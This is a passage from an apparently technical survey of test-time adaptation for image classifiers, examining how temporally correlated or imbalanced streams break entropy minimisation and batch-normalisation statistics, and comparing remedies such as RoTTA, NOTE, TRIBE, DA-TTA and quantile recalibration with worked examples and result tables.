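The damage becomes permanent before any error appears. At $b=1.7$, a B image has $z=-0.3$ and still gets the correct label. But even balanced batches would now raise $b$ further, because an A image contributes 0.087 upwards and a B image only 0.073 downwards. Balanced batches have this effect once $b$ is above about 1.6. Once $b$ passes 2, B images push it upwards too, because the entropy step strengthens whatever label an image currently has, so errors accumulate from batch to batch.

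Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, described the same process geometrically. Minimising entropy moves the decision boundary away from the images in the current batch. After two batches from one class, the boundary has moved past the region where the other class lies, so the first image of that class to arrive is misclassified.

They also found that the failure is hard to notice. When they ran entropy minimisation at three learning rates on batches grouped by class, accuracy collapsed at two of them, but the entropy curves gave no usable sign of which runs were failing. Entropy falls both when the network becomes more accurate and when it settles on one class, so an operator without labels can't tell from a falling curve which is happening.

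A lower learning rate slows the drift, but settings that work on one stream can fail badly on another. Boudiaf and colleagues built 12 validation streams from three versions of ImageNet, with even or skewed class frequencies and random or grouped order. They tuned Tent on one stream and applied the chosen settings to the others. In the worst case, accuracy was 66 percentage points below that of the unadapted network. Tuning for each stream separately is not possible in practice, because it requires labels and advance knowledge of the conditions.

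The group then chose the settings with the best average over all 12 streams and tried them on seven new ones. With the ResNet-50 used for tuning, Tent averaged 49.7% accuracy, compared with 52.1% without adaptation. With another ResNet-50, trained on the same images by a slightly different recipe, Tent averaged 28.5%, compared with 53.4% without adaptation. These averages show how fragile the settings are, but they don't isolate the effect of correlation, because four of the seven streams were in random order.

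Adaptation can also collapse when batches are not correlated. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used entropy minimisation to adapt a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, shuffled so that the classes arrived in random order. The network used group normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within each image and so does not depend on batch statistics. Adaptation worked at noise severity 3, but at severity 5 the network came to predict the same class for nearly every image. The severe noise had made many of the early predictions wrong, and minimising entropy under those conditions can push a network towards a single class.

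During the collapse, the size of the gradient first rose sharply and then fell almost to zero. The fall follows from the slope above, since $p(1-p)$ vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. A network that assigns probabilities near 1 to all its predictions therefore has almost no gradient left to correct its errors. SAR, the method this group developed, discards samples that are likely to produce large gradients.

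Niu and colleagues found another sign inside the network by averaging the features of a batch and passing the average through the classifier. On a shuffled stream, this average should not belong to any one class, so a confident prediction for it indicates a bias. This bias began to grow before accuracy fell. The test is ambiguous on a correlated stream, because if a batch contains only cars, a network that is working correctly should also be confident that the average is a car.

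In the one-channel example, batch normalisation spreads a batch containing only class A across both sides of the decision boundary, so the network labels half of the images B. An entropy step then makes the network more confident in all its labels, including the wrong ones. At first, this reinforces the false split instead of moving every prediction towards one class.

### Comparing the unlabelled loss with the true loss

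With labels, which researchers have and a deployed system does not, it is possible to check directly whether an entropy step helps. Let $\psi$ be the entropy loss and $\ell$ the true loss, here the cross-entropy between the predictions and the correct labels. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ along the entropy gradient changes the true loss by about $-\eta\,\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle$. A step along the true gradient would change it by about $-\eta\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$. The ratio of the two is the alignment,

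$$a=\frac{\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2}.$$

An alignment of 0.17 means a small entropy step lowers the true loss 17% as much as a supervised step with the same learning rate. If the alignment $a$ is negative, the entropy step raises the true loss.

*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* reports this quantity for Tent on ImageNet-C, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Three of the streams drew their classes from a Dirichlet distribution, and the last drew them uniformly.

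| Dirichlet concentration | Alignment $a$ | Tent's change in accuracy | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 points | 0 of 15 |
| 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 points | 12 of 15 |
| 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 points | 15 of 15 |
| Uniform | +0.171 | +14.66 points | 15 of 15 |

Alignment and the accuracy gain from Tent both fall as correlation rises, but they are negative only at the lowest concentration. If the class shares were redrawn for each period, that concentration would give about two effective classes at a time, and a concentration of 0.01 would give about 11. So on a benchmark with 1,000 classes, batches can be quite strongly correlated before Tent reduces accuracy.

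The paper concludes that the sign of the alignment separates successful adaptation from collapse, and that this explains the collapses reported in earlier work. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it. Only one of the four alignments is negative, so the claimed boundary at zero rests on a single stream. The description of the experiment also omits the network, the batch size, the number of runs, and whether the gradients come from the source model or from later in the stream. If some come from a network that had already collapsed, the collapse could have caused the negative alignment.

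Batch statistics offer a rival explanation, because Tent uses them too. The ImageNet-C errors that Li and colleagues measured with batch statistics alone imply a change of −9.0 points at a concentration of 0.001, +4.1 at 0.01 and +9.3 at 0.1. These changes resemble Tent's column in the table, although they involve no gradient step. The experiments may use different networks and build the stream differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, biased statistics could explain both sets of results. They cause wrong predictions, which lower accuracy directly, and an entropy gradient computed from wrong predictions will be poorly aligned. A cleaner test would hold the statistics fixed, for example at values from a balanced sample, and change only the order of the classes during the updates.

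The average alignment also does not show which corruptions Tent will improve. At a concentration of 0.01 the average is positive, but Tent did not help on three of the 15 corruptions. Across benchmarks, a higher alignment does not always mean a larger gain. On shuffled CIFAR-10-C the alignment was only 0.066 and Tent gained 22.96 points, while on CIFAR-100-C it was 0.705 and Tent gained 14.13. This may be partly because $a$ depends on the relative size of the two gradients as well as the angle between them, which makes its values hard to compare between networks. Its sign can still be compared, and the paper's bounds on recovery time require $a$ to be positive.

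### Small batches and mixed domains

Small batches and mixed domains also make batch statistics unreliable, and papers often test them alongside correlation. Each problem affects the statistics differently, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

A small random batch gives noisy statistics. In the one-channel example, the mean of $n$ images drawn at random from a balanced stream has a standard deviation of $1.12/\sqrt n$, which is 0.14 for 64 images and 0.56 for four. The mean of a batch that is 90% A differs from the balanced mean by 0.8, about as much as that of a typical random batch of two. But random errors vary in sign from batch to batch, so averaging over recent batches removes most of them. The error from correlation keeps the same sign throughout a run, so averaging helps only if it covers several runs of different classes.

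Larger batches help in both cases, but predictions then arrive later and the network adapts less often.

When a batch mixes domains, adaptation can fail even if the batch is large and perfectly balanced. Suppose that the weather adds 3 to half of the images and leaves the others unchanged. The batch mean is then 1.5, which lies below both shifted classes and above both unshifted ones. The classifier labels 84% of the shifted B images as A and 84% of the unshifted A images as B. Its total error is 42%, compared with 26% when it uses the source statistics. Adding more images from the same mixture would only make the estimate of this unsuitable mean more precise.

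Niu and colleagues tested Tent under all three conditions on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They used networks with batch normalisation, networks with group normalisation, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The transformer uses layer normalisation, which, like group normalisation, normalises each image's features separately. The table gives accuracy.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent, classes in order | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed |
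|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |

With batch normalisation, Tent's accuracy fell to 2.1% when classes arrived in order and to 0.1%, the rate for random guessing among 1,000 classes, when images arrived one at a time. The other two networks had nearly the same accuracy in both cases, so neither class order nor batch size seems to determine their results. This supports the view that correlation does harm mainly through batch statistics.

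Removing batch statistics does not fix the weakness of the loss, however. The transformer averaged 47.3% accuracy with Tent, which improved its results on 12 of the 15 corruptions, often by more than 20 points, but lowered its accuracy from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost. With Tent, the accuracy of the ResNet with group normalisation rose from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelated images but fell from 33.6% to 1.8% in fog. Changing the type of normalisation can also introduce new failures. On shuffled images with severe Gaussian noise, Tent worked with batch normalisation but failed on the ResNet with group normalisation.

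The misplaced mean in the one-channel example cannot explain the poor results on mixed corruptions, because neither network in that column uses batch statistics. The mixed stream was also much longer, with 750,000 images in a single run. In the other two tests, the network adapted to each corruption separately, on at most 100,000 images. A collapse on the mixed stream therefore had at least seven times as long to develop, and it affected everything that followed. At severity 3, the transformer did not collapse on the mixed stream and improved from 53.8% to 70.2%, so mixing domains is not harmful in itself when the network starts with mostly correct predictions.

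## Estimating normalisation statistics from a biased stream

A single correlated batch cannot show whether a channel's mean moved because of the weather or because of the classes in the batch. Researchers try to separate the two using further evidence, such as the training statistics, earlier batches, individual images, or the network's predictions of which classes are present. Any of these can also mislead, and the one-channel example helps show how. In that example, class A has a mean of +1 and class B has a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bad weather adds 3 to every value, so the correct boundary moves from 0 to 3.

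### Mixing source and batch statistics

The simplest repair is a weighted average. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) treats the source statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images. With a source mean $\mu_S$ and a mean $\mu_B$ from a batch of $n$ images, the layer uses

$$\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_S+w\,\mu_B,\qquad w=\frac{n}{N+n},$$

and it combines the variances in the same way.

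Mixing source and batch statistics, with weight $w$ on the batch, multiplies the batch's class bias by $w$, but it also multiplies the correction for the weather by $w$. Suppose the stream alternates between batches with 90% A and batches with 90% B. If the weather adds 1, equal weights give 20% error, compared with 25% for source statistics and 31% for batch statistics. If it adds 3, equal weights give 46%, nearly as bad as the 50% for source statistics. The best fixed weight therefore depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

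Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, give each channel its own weight. Before deployment they compare how the network responds to clean and altered training images, and then tune the weights on labelled training data. A channel that reacts mostly to the lighting can rely on the test batch, while a channel that carries class information keeps more of its source statistics. They also correct the variance:

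$$\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_S^2+w\,\sigma_B^2+w(1-w)(\mu_B-\mu_S)^2.$$

The last term accounts for the extra variance from pooling two groups with different means. The weights stay fixed during use, so how well they suit real weather depends on how closely the altered training images resembled it.

A weight can also grow as data arrive. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (Touko, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tests this on electrical signals from forearm muscles, which a prosthetic hand could use to recognise the grasp its wearer intends. Ten people, each wearing 14 electrodes, performed seven grasps in ten sessions over five days. The signals change from day to day as electrodes move and muscles tire. A network trained on seven sessions recognised 85.6% of held-out samples from those sessions, but only 56.7% of samples from new ones.

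Their layer averages over everything it has received so far in the session and gives that average the weight

$$w(t)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{r\,t}{N}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of samples so far, $N$ is the expected number in the session, and $r$ sets the speed. With $r=2$, the source statistics drop out halfway through.

Tests with fixed weights show why the weight on the new statistics should grow as data arrives. After 2 or 4 repetitions of a grasp, a large weight could lower accuracy because the few movements seen so far represented the full set poorly. After 7 or 14 repetitions, larger weights helped, and accuracy recovered to about 69%. In the online version, the fastest schedule for increasing the weight made the error oscillate early in the session.

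The formula counts samples, however, so a minute of one grasp raises $w$ as much as a minute containing all seven. Touko and colleagues also found an alternative that needed less data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the source features and adjusted a small set of added weights until features from the new session matched it. This raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points whether the network had received a tenth of a repetition or 21 repetitions. Adapting the normalisation statistics gained almost nothing from a tenth of a repetition and 12 points from 21. The mixture method's gain from a tenth of a repetition is surprising, because so little data lasts less than a second and can hardly represent seven grasps. Touko and colleagues attribute this gain to the mixture's richer statistics but do not test that explanation separately.

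### Running averages and the cost of stability

An average over the whole session gives each new sample less influence than the last. After an hour of sunshine, it would need an hour of rain to move halfway. Systems that must follow repeated changes usually take an exponential running average instead, in which old data fade at a constant rate:

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mu+\alpha\,\mu_B.$$

The averaging rate $\alpha$ is the weight of the newest statistics in the running average. If the true mean jumps to a new value and stays there, the gap remaining after $n$ updates is $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the original gap. With $\alpha=0.05$, the average covers half the distance in 14 updates and 90% in 45. If a camera records 30 frames a second and each batch holds 64 images, 14 updates take about 30 seconds and 45 take about a minute and a half.

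A run of images from one class shifts the average in the same way as a change in the weather. Suppose the average has settled at the correct value of 3 and only A images follow, with a mean of 4. After 14 batches, the boundary is at 3.5 and the network labels 16% of the A images as B. After 45 batches, the boundary is at 3.9 and the network mislabels 42% of them.

A lower rate reduces this drag but takes longer to follow a real shift. The last column of the table is for a long stream in constant weather, with a run of 14 batches of only A, then a run of 14 of only B, and so on. It gives the error on the last batch of a run.

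| Averaging rate α | Updates to cover half of a shift | Updates to cover 90% | Error at the end of a one-class run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 45 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 11 | 43% |

Batch statistics would give 50% error on every batch of this stream, so even the highest rate is an improvement. The best rate depends on how long runs of one class last compared with the time between real shifts. If a traffic jam lasts longer than a rain shower, no value of $\alpha$ lets the estimates adapt to the rain without also adapting to the jam.

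The variance estimate is also wrong, because a running average of batch variances settles at 0.25, the variance of every one-class batch, while the variance of the whole stream is 1.25. The layer then divides by too small a number and makes every response too large.

RoTTA's robust batch normalisation avoids both problems by changing which images go into the average. Yuan and colleagues start from the source statistics and update them with the mean and variance of a memory bank, which holds similar numbers of images from each predicted class. If the memory is balanced, every update moves the boundary towards 3, even while the camera sees only A, and its variance includes the distance between classes. When making predictions, RoTTA normalises each image with the stored statistics, so the other images in the batch don't affect the normalisation.

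The balance depends on predicted labels, which become unreliable under a severe shift. The memory also adds its own delay, because just after a change it still contains images from the old conditions.

*DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) keeps a running average of the incoming batches themselves and addresses a complication in the gradient step. If the layer treats stored statistics as constants, the gradient ignores the way a parameter change in one layer alters the statistics of the next. DELTA therefore normalises with the batch statistics and then rescales and offsets the result:

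$$\frac{F-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}+\frac{\mu_B-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

DELTA produces the same normalised output as using the running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When computing gradients, however, it holds the two correction terms constant and lets the gradient pass through the batch statistics. This makes the update more consistent, but a run of samples from one class still biases the running average.

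### Single images, components and classes

NOTE avoids the class mix of the batch by looking at one image at a time. A channel produces a map of $L$ responses for each image, and these have their own mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. If the image resembled the training data and the responses were independent, $\tilde\mu$ would differ from the stored mean $\bar\mu$ only by sampling error, which has a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma/\sqrt L$. Instance-aware normalisation, the layer that Gong and colleagues designed for NOTE, corrects only the part of the difference that exceeds a multiple $\kappa$ of this error:

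$$\hat\mu=\bar\mu+\psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\ \kappa\,\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt L}\right),\qquad \psi(x;\lambda)=\begin{cases}x-\lambda & x>\lambda\\ x+\lambda & x<-\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It treats the variance the same way, with a standard error of $\bar\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(L-1)}$.

For example, if a channel has 64 positions, a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 1, and $\kappa=4$, the threshold is $4\times 1/8=0.5$. An image with a mean of 0.3 keeps the stored statistics. An image with a mean of 2 gets $\hat\mu=1.5$, which leaves an average response of 0.5 after subtraction.

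An image with a mean of 4 also ends up at 0.5. Once two images are far above the threshold, the layer removes the difference between their average responses. If that difference came from their classes, the network has to tell the classes apart by the pattern of responses across positions. Neighbouring positions in a photograph tend to resemble each other, so the real sampling error is larger than the formula gives, though a larger $\kappa$ can compensate.

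*Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics* (Tomar, Vray and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces UnMix-TNS, which stores several sets of statistics, called components, for each layer. The method compares each image's statistics with the components, blends them mainly into the most similar ones, and averages over all components to normalise the image. It then updates each component with the images that resemble it. In the example, one component might settle near 4 and another near 2. Their average is 3 whether the current batch contains mostly A or mostly B. The components need no class labels, so they can also separate images by weather in a batch that mixes domains.

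TRIBE separates the statistics by predicted class instead. Su, Xu and Jia (2024), in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, keep a running mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ for each of the $K$ classes and give all classes equal weight:

$$\mu=\frac1K\sum_k\mu_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1K\sum_k\left[\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2\right].$$

With means of 4 and 2, this gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.25, exactly the values for a balanced stream.

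Both methods can go wrong when the weather changes during a long run of one class. Suppose only A images arrive after the rain begins. The statistics for A move to 4, but those for B stay at their dry-weather value of −1, so the boundary settles at 1.5. The first B images to arrive in the rain have a mean of 2, and the network labels 84% of them as A. TRIBE then uses those mislabelled images to update the statistics for A. RoTTA has a similar weakness, because its memory cannot contain rainy images of B before any arrive. No method can measure how rain affects a class without images of that class in the rain, although it could assume that rain shifts every class by a similar amount.

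### Aligning features with the source

The methods above estimate suitable statistics for the test stream. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, instead train the network to give test images the same feature statistics as training images. Their method, DA-TTA, starts by mixing the source statistics with those of the first test batch and then keeps the result fixed. Later batches cannot change the normalisation directly. They act only through gradient steps on the scales and offsets, with the loss

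$$L=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\left|m_c-m_c^S\right|+\left|v_c-v_c^S\right|\right).$$

Here $m_c$ and $v_c$ are the mean and variance of channel $c$ in the normalisation layer's output, computed over the positions of an image. The superscript $S$ marks their averages over the training data.

Someone has to run training images through the network once to obtain these averages, but the deployed system doesn't need the images afterwards. The average $m_c^S$ should be close to the trained offset $\beta_c$, but $v_c^S$ can't be recovered from a standard network file because the stored variance combines variation within images and between them.

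Wang, Chi and colleagues argue that a fixed target avoids conflicting updates between batches, but that target is an average over all classes. A batch of cars still pulls the offsets towards values at which cars look like the average training image, and a batch of pedestrians pulls them in another direction. The network is protected because each gradient step is small and the pulls can cancel over many batches, much as they do in a running average.

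The group compared DA-TTA with earlier methods on correlated streams, each with one corruption at severity 5. It used a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 for the two CIFAR datasets and sorted all 50,000 images of ImageNet-C by class. The table gives average errors.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% |
| Batch statistics | 75.7% | 55.3% | 95.8% |
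| NOTE | 29.4% | 54.5% | 88.9% |
| DELTA | not reported | not reported | 78.1% |
| MEMO | 34.4% | 39.3% | 75.2% |
| RoTTA | 27.6% | 43.5% | 71.0% |
| DA-TTA | 24.3% | 31.6% | 64.8% |

NOTE may have done poorly on the two larger datasets because this comparison gave all methods the same ready-made networks, whereas Gong and colleagues train NOTE's source network with instance-aware layers in place. RoTTA's lead over DELTA fits the argument for balanced samples, though the two methods also use different losses.

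MEMO mixes source and test statistics and adapts to augmented copies of each image. It beat the source model on all three datasets, but it is very slow. On 50,000 ImageNet-C images, Niu and colleagues measured 55,980 seconds of computation for MEMO and 110 for Tent.

DA-TTA's results come from both alignment and minimising entropy on confident predictions. Alignment alone gave errors of 28.1%, 35.8% and 70.1%, slightly worse than RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C. Adding entropy minimisation improved the results, even though Tent, which also minimises entropy, had 77.0% error on CIFAR-10-C in the same experiments. Entropy minimisation seems far less harmful on a correlated stream when other parts of the method keep the features near their source distribution.

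The method also helped with differences that did not come from image filters. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles and textures, it lowered the error from 63.8% to 58.5% on a correlated stream. RoTTA reached 61.5%, and the other adaptation methods in that test did worse than the source model.

For streams with several domains, DA-TTA adds a shift detector. It averages the alignment loss over a short window of recent batches and over a longer one, and declares a new domain when

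$$\text{short-term average}>\tau\times\text{long-term average}.$$

DA-TTA then restores the original scales and offsets and computes new normalisation statistics by mixing those of the source and the current batch. On all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, with images still sorted by class, it had 68.6% error, compared with 82.0% for the source model, 84.2% for RoTTA and 89.8% for DELTA. RoTTA had 54.6% error when it adapted to fog alone and 96.6% when it adapted to fog after the other 14 corruptions. DELTA's error rose from 64.0% to 95.2%. Much of their error on fog after the full sequence therefore came from what they carried over from earlier corruptions.

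This sequence suits the detector because every change is abrupt and each domain is long. In a gradual shift, the long-term average could rise along with the short-term one and keep their ratio below $\tau$. A sudden run of one class also raises the alignment loss and could trigger a reset even when the weather is constant. Resetting on a correlated stream is also risky because the batch that supplies the new statistics may contain only one or two classes.

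### Group and layer normalisation

A developer who can still choose the network can avoid batch statistics by using group or layer normalisation, which compute means and variances within each image. Group normalisation computes them over each group of channels, and layer normalisation over all the features or, in a transformer, over the features of each patch.

Niu and colleagues tested whether this makes adaptation more stable. To test class imbalance, they built a stream of 1,000 steps with 100 noisy ImageNet images each, favoured a different class at every step, and raised the imbalance until each step held a single class. Tent's accuracy fell steeply with batch normalisation but stayed fairly steady with the other two types at severity 3. When they varied the batch size, accuracy with batch normalisation dropped severely below eight images, while accuracy with the other two types hardly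 changed between one image and 64 at severity 3.

This rule has important exceptions. Besides the collapse under severe Gaussian noise, on the stream that mixes 15 corruptions Tent lowered the accuracy of the network with group normalisation from 54.0% to 33.1% even at severity 3, where the transformer improved. Test-time training with rotation prediction, by contrast, worked better on the ResNet with group normalisation than on the transformer, whose results varied widely with the order of the samples. It was also fairly stable with batch normalisation. Niu and colleagues explain its stability at a batch size of one by its use of many augmented copies of the image, which form a batch.

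The comparison used published networks, which differ in architecture and training recipe as well as in normalisation. The two versions of ResNet-50 already differed by 12.6 points before adaptation. The results support choosing a network without batch normalisation for correlated streams, but they don't show how much of the stability comes from the normalisation layer itself. This option isn't available for a network already in use, because its weights depend on the normalisation it was trained with.

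### Buffer layers

Two proposals from 2025 leave the trained normalisation layers in place and adapt something else. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2025) adds small modules beside the network's early layers. Each module applies 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions, scales the result by a learned coefficient and adds it to the original features. The adaptation loss updates only these modules, so deleting them restores the source model.

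With two images per batch, the change cut Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 82.6% to 37.1%, below the source model's 43.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, however, one network still had 89.9% error at that batch size, against 46.8% for the source model. RoTTA, which takes its statistics from a memory and a running average, had 21.6% error on CIFAR-10-C at the same batch size without a buffer and 21.3% with one. For small batches, better statistics therefore helped more than putting the updates in a buffer.

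On a sequence of changing corruptions, buffers lowered Tent's error from 86.9% to 29.2% on CIFAR-10-C but only from 98.4% to 97.7% on CIFAR-100-C. They helped some other methods more on CIFAR-100-C. For example, the error of EATA, an entropy method that selects its samples, fell from 87.4% to 53.0%. But the best buffered method still had 49.6% error, while both networks that Kim and colleagues used on that dataset had less than 47% without adaptation. The main experiments do not vary the order of the classes, so they do not show how well buffers work under temporal correlation.

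The study also found that group normalisation doesn't prevent adaptation from failing on small batches. A ResNet with group normalisation had 72.8% error on ImageNet-C without adaptation. When Tent adapted its normalisation layers, the error was unchanged at 16 images per batch but rose to 85.6% at four and 94.5% at two. Buffers barely changed these results. Group normalisation's statistics don't depend on the batch, but the gradients become noisier as batches shrink, and the network takes eight times as many steps at two images per batch as at 16.

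The buffer's position in the network also affects error. With four images per batch on CIFAR-10-C, Tent had 29.4% error with a buffer early in the network, 33.9% with one in the middle and 64.6% with one near the end. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the shifts mainly affect low-level features such as texture. This may not hold for shifts in how people depict things, such as those in DomainNet.

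### Quantile recalibration

Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, replace the mean and variance with the full shape of each channel's distribution. They run 10,000 training images through the network and store 101 percentiles for each channel, from the lowest value to the highest, measured just after the normalisation layer. During use, they compute the same percentiles $p_j^T$ for the test batch and map them onto the stored ones, $p_j^S$. A value $x$ between $p_j^T$ and $p_{j+1}^T$ becomes

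$$p_j^S+\frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\left(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\right).$$

The method takes no gradient steps and works with any normalisation layer. In theory, it can undo any corruption that stretches or squeezes a channel's values without changing their order, whereas matching the mean and variance can undo only a scaling and an offset. The proof compares exact distributions in a network with one hidden layer. A real batch gives only estimates of these distributions, and the extremes are especially noisy. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore replace the lowest and highest stored values with averages from 1,000 random samples of 100. On ResNet-50 with batches of 128, this raised average ImageNet-C accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%, while clipping the extremes reduced it to 3.4%.

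The next table gives average accuracy over 19 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, again with batches of 128.

| Network | No adaptation | Batch statistics | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 19.4% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 32.6% | not applicable | 36.2% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on more data | 40.6% | not applicable | 45.6% |
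| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 24.6% | not applicable | 29.0% |

With batch normalisation, using the full distribution improves accuracy by only about one percentage point over using the mean and variance. The method is more useful for the other networks, which have no batch statistics to replace. But it can reduce accuracy under mild damage. At severity 1, the accuracy of the ResNet with group normalisation fell from 70.6% to 69.0%. The experiments also reset Tent and SAR after every batch, so they don't show how recalibration compares with methods that adapt over a whole stream.

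Mehrbod and colleagues varied the corruption, severity and batch size in their main experiments, but not the order of the classes. In the one-channel example, correlated classes would hurt this method more than they hurt batch statistics. The training data were half A and half B, so recalibration maps the lower half of every batch into the range typical of B in training. If 90 of every 100 images in a batch are A, the lower half contains all 10 B images and 40 A images, which gives 40% error compared with 31% for batch statistics. At 70% A, the errors are 20% and 8%. The method matches the whole training distribution, including its class proportions, so it needs batches with a similar mix of classes.

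## Building balanced batches from a memory of past samples

The memory bank from which RoTTA takes its normalisation statistics can also supply the images for the gradient steps. A run of car images then has much less influence on both the statistics and the gradient steps, because cars fill only their share of the bank. The drawback is that the system has to store some past images instead of discarding every batch after use.

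### Prediction-balanced reservoir sampling in NOTE

Gong and colleagues gave NOTE a memory that holds 64 images. When an image arrives, NOTE predicts its class and then either stores or discards the image. Each stored image keeps its predicted class as a pseudo-label, which is used as if it were the true label.

1. While the memory has free places, NOTE stores every image.
2. Once the memory is full, NOTE finds the class with the most stored images, or several classes if they tie.
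3. If the new image belongs to a smaller class, it replaces a random image from a largest class.
4. If the new image belongs to a largest class, it replaces a random image of its own class with probability $m/n$. Here $m$ is the number of stored images of that class, and $n$ is the number NOTE has assigned to the class so far, including the new one. Otherwise NOTE discards the image.

The probability $m/n$ comes from reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fair sample from a stream of unknown length. Suppose a class has six places. Its 12th image enters with probability 6/12 and its 600th with probability 6/600, or 1%. An image already in the memory survives the arrival of image $n$ with probability

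$$1-\frac{6}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{6}=\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If each earlier image had a $6/(n-1)$ chance of being in the memory, its chance is now $6/n$, the same as for the new image. The stored images therefore represent the whole history of the class evenly.

In practice the counts are rarely equal. With ten classes and 64 places, the most even split gives four classes seven images each and the other six classes six each, and an image from one of the smaller classes always gets in. On a shuffled stream, this rule would admit about 60% of all images and refresh the memory quickly. In a long run of one class, it admits at most the first image, and reservoir sampling admits the rest with decreasing probability.

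After every 64 images, NOTE moves its normalisation statistics 1% of the way towards those of the samples in memory and updates the scales and offsets with one entropy-minimisation step. The table shows the error on correlated streams with one corruption at a time.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 66.6% |
| Instance-aware normalisation, no memory | 24.6% | 54.5% |
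| Balanced memory, ordinary batch normalisation | 27.5% | 51.7% |
| Instance-aware normalisation and plain reservoir sampling | 20.5% | 48.2% |
| Complete NOTE | 21.1% | 47.0% |

With ordinary batch normalisation, the balanced memory removed most of the effect of class order. Its error on shuffled CIFAR-10-C images was 25.8%, only 1.7 points lower than on correlated ones. The balancing rule seems to matter less, since plain reservoir sampling, which ignores the predicted classes, did slightly better on CIFAR-10-C and slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. A random sample of the past is already fairly balanced when each class returns several times.

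NOTE also reduced the source model's error on the three recorded streams, from 62.6% to 51.0% on HARTH, from 50.2% to 45.4% on ExtraSensory, and from 12.3% to 10.9% on KITTI. The drop on KITTI was smaller than the variation between training runs.

In these tests, the input condition stayed the same within a stream, so an old image was as useful as a new one. But if the condition changes from fog to snow, a memory that represents the whole past evenly will keep many foggy images.

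### The memory and loss of RoTTA

Yuan and colleagues designed RoTTA for streams in which the weather and the mix of classes both change. It gives each of the $K$ predicted classes an equal share, $N/K$, of a memory with $N$ places. It also gives each image a score that combines its age $A$, counted in images since it arrived, with the entropy $H$ of its prediction:

$$S=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}}+\frac{H}{\log K}.$$

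A high score means an image can be discarded. The age term starts at 0.5 and approaches 1, while the entropy term ranges from 0 to 1.

If the new image's class has less than its share of the memory, RoTTA stores the image when there is a free place. When the memory is full, it compares the new image with the highest-scoring image in the largest class or classes. If the new image's class already has its full share, RoTTA compares it with the highest-scoring image in that class instead. In both comparisons, the new image replaces the stored one only if its score is lower.

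For example, suppose a network has ten classes and its memory has 64 places, so each class has a share of 6.4 and can hold seven images. The memory already holds seven images of cars when another image arrives. The network gives the new image a probability of 0.6 for car, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.1 for bicycle, so its entropy is 0.90. Two of the stored car images compare with the new one as follows, and the other five have lower scores.

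| Image | Age | Entropy | Age term | Entropy term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Recent car, uncertain prediction | 24 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Old car, confident prediction | 128 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The new image replaces the recent car. With an entropy of 1.05 it would have scored 0.96, and RoTTA would have discarded it.

Under this formula, some images can also stay in the memory indefinitely. An image with a fully confident prediction never scores above 1, however old it is. A new image with more than half of the maximum entropy scores above 1 on arrival, so it cannot replace the confident one. If sudden heavy rain makes every prediction uncertain, the memory may keep its dry-weather images.

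RoTTA trains two copies of the network. The student learns from the predictions of the teacher, and the teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. The teacher classifies the batch, and these predictions are final.
2. RoTTA applies the replacement rule to each image in turn.
3. It updates its stored normalisation statistics from the memory.
4. The student takes one gradient step on the stored images, which changes only the scales and offsets.
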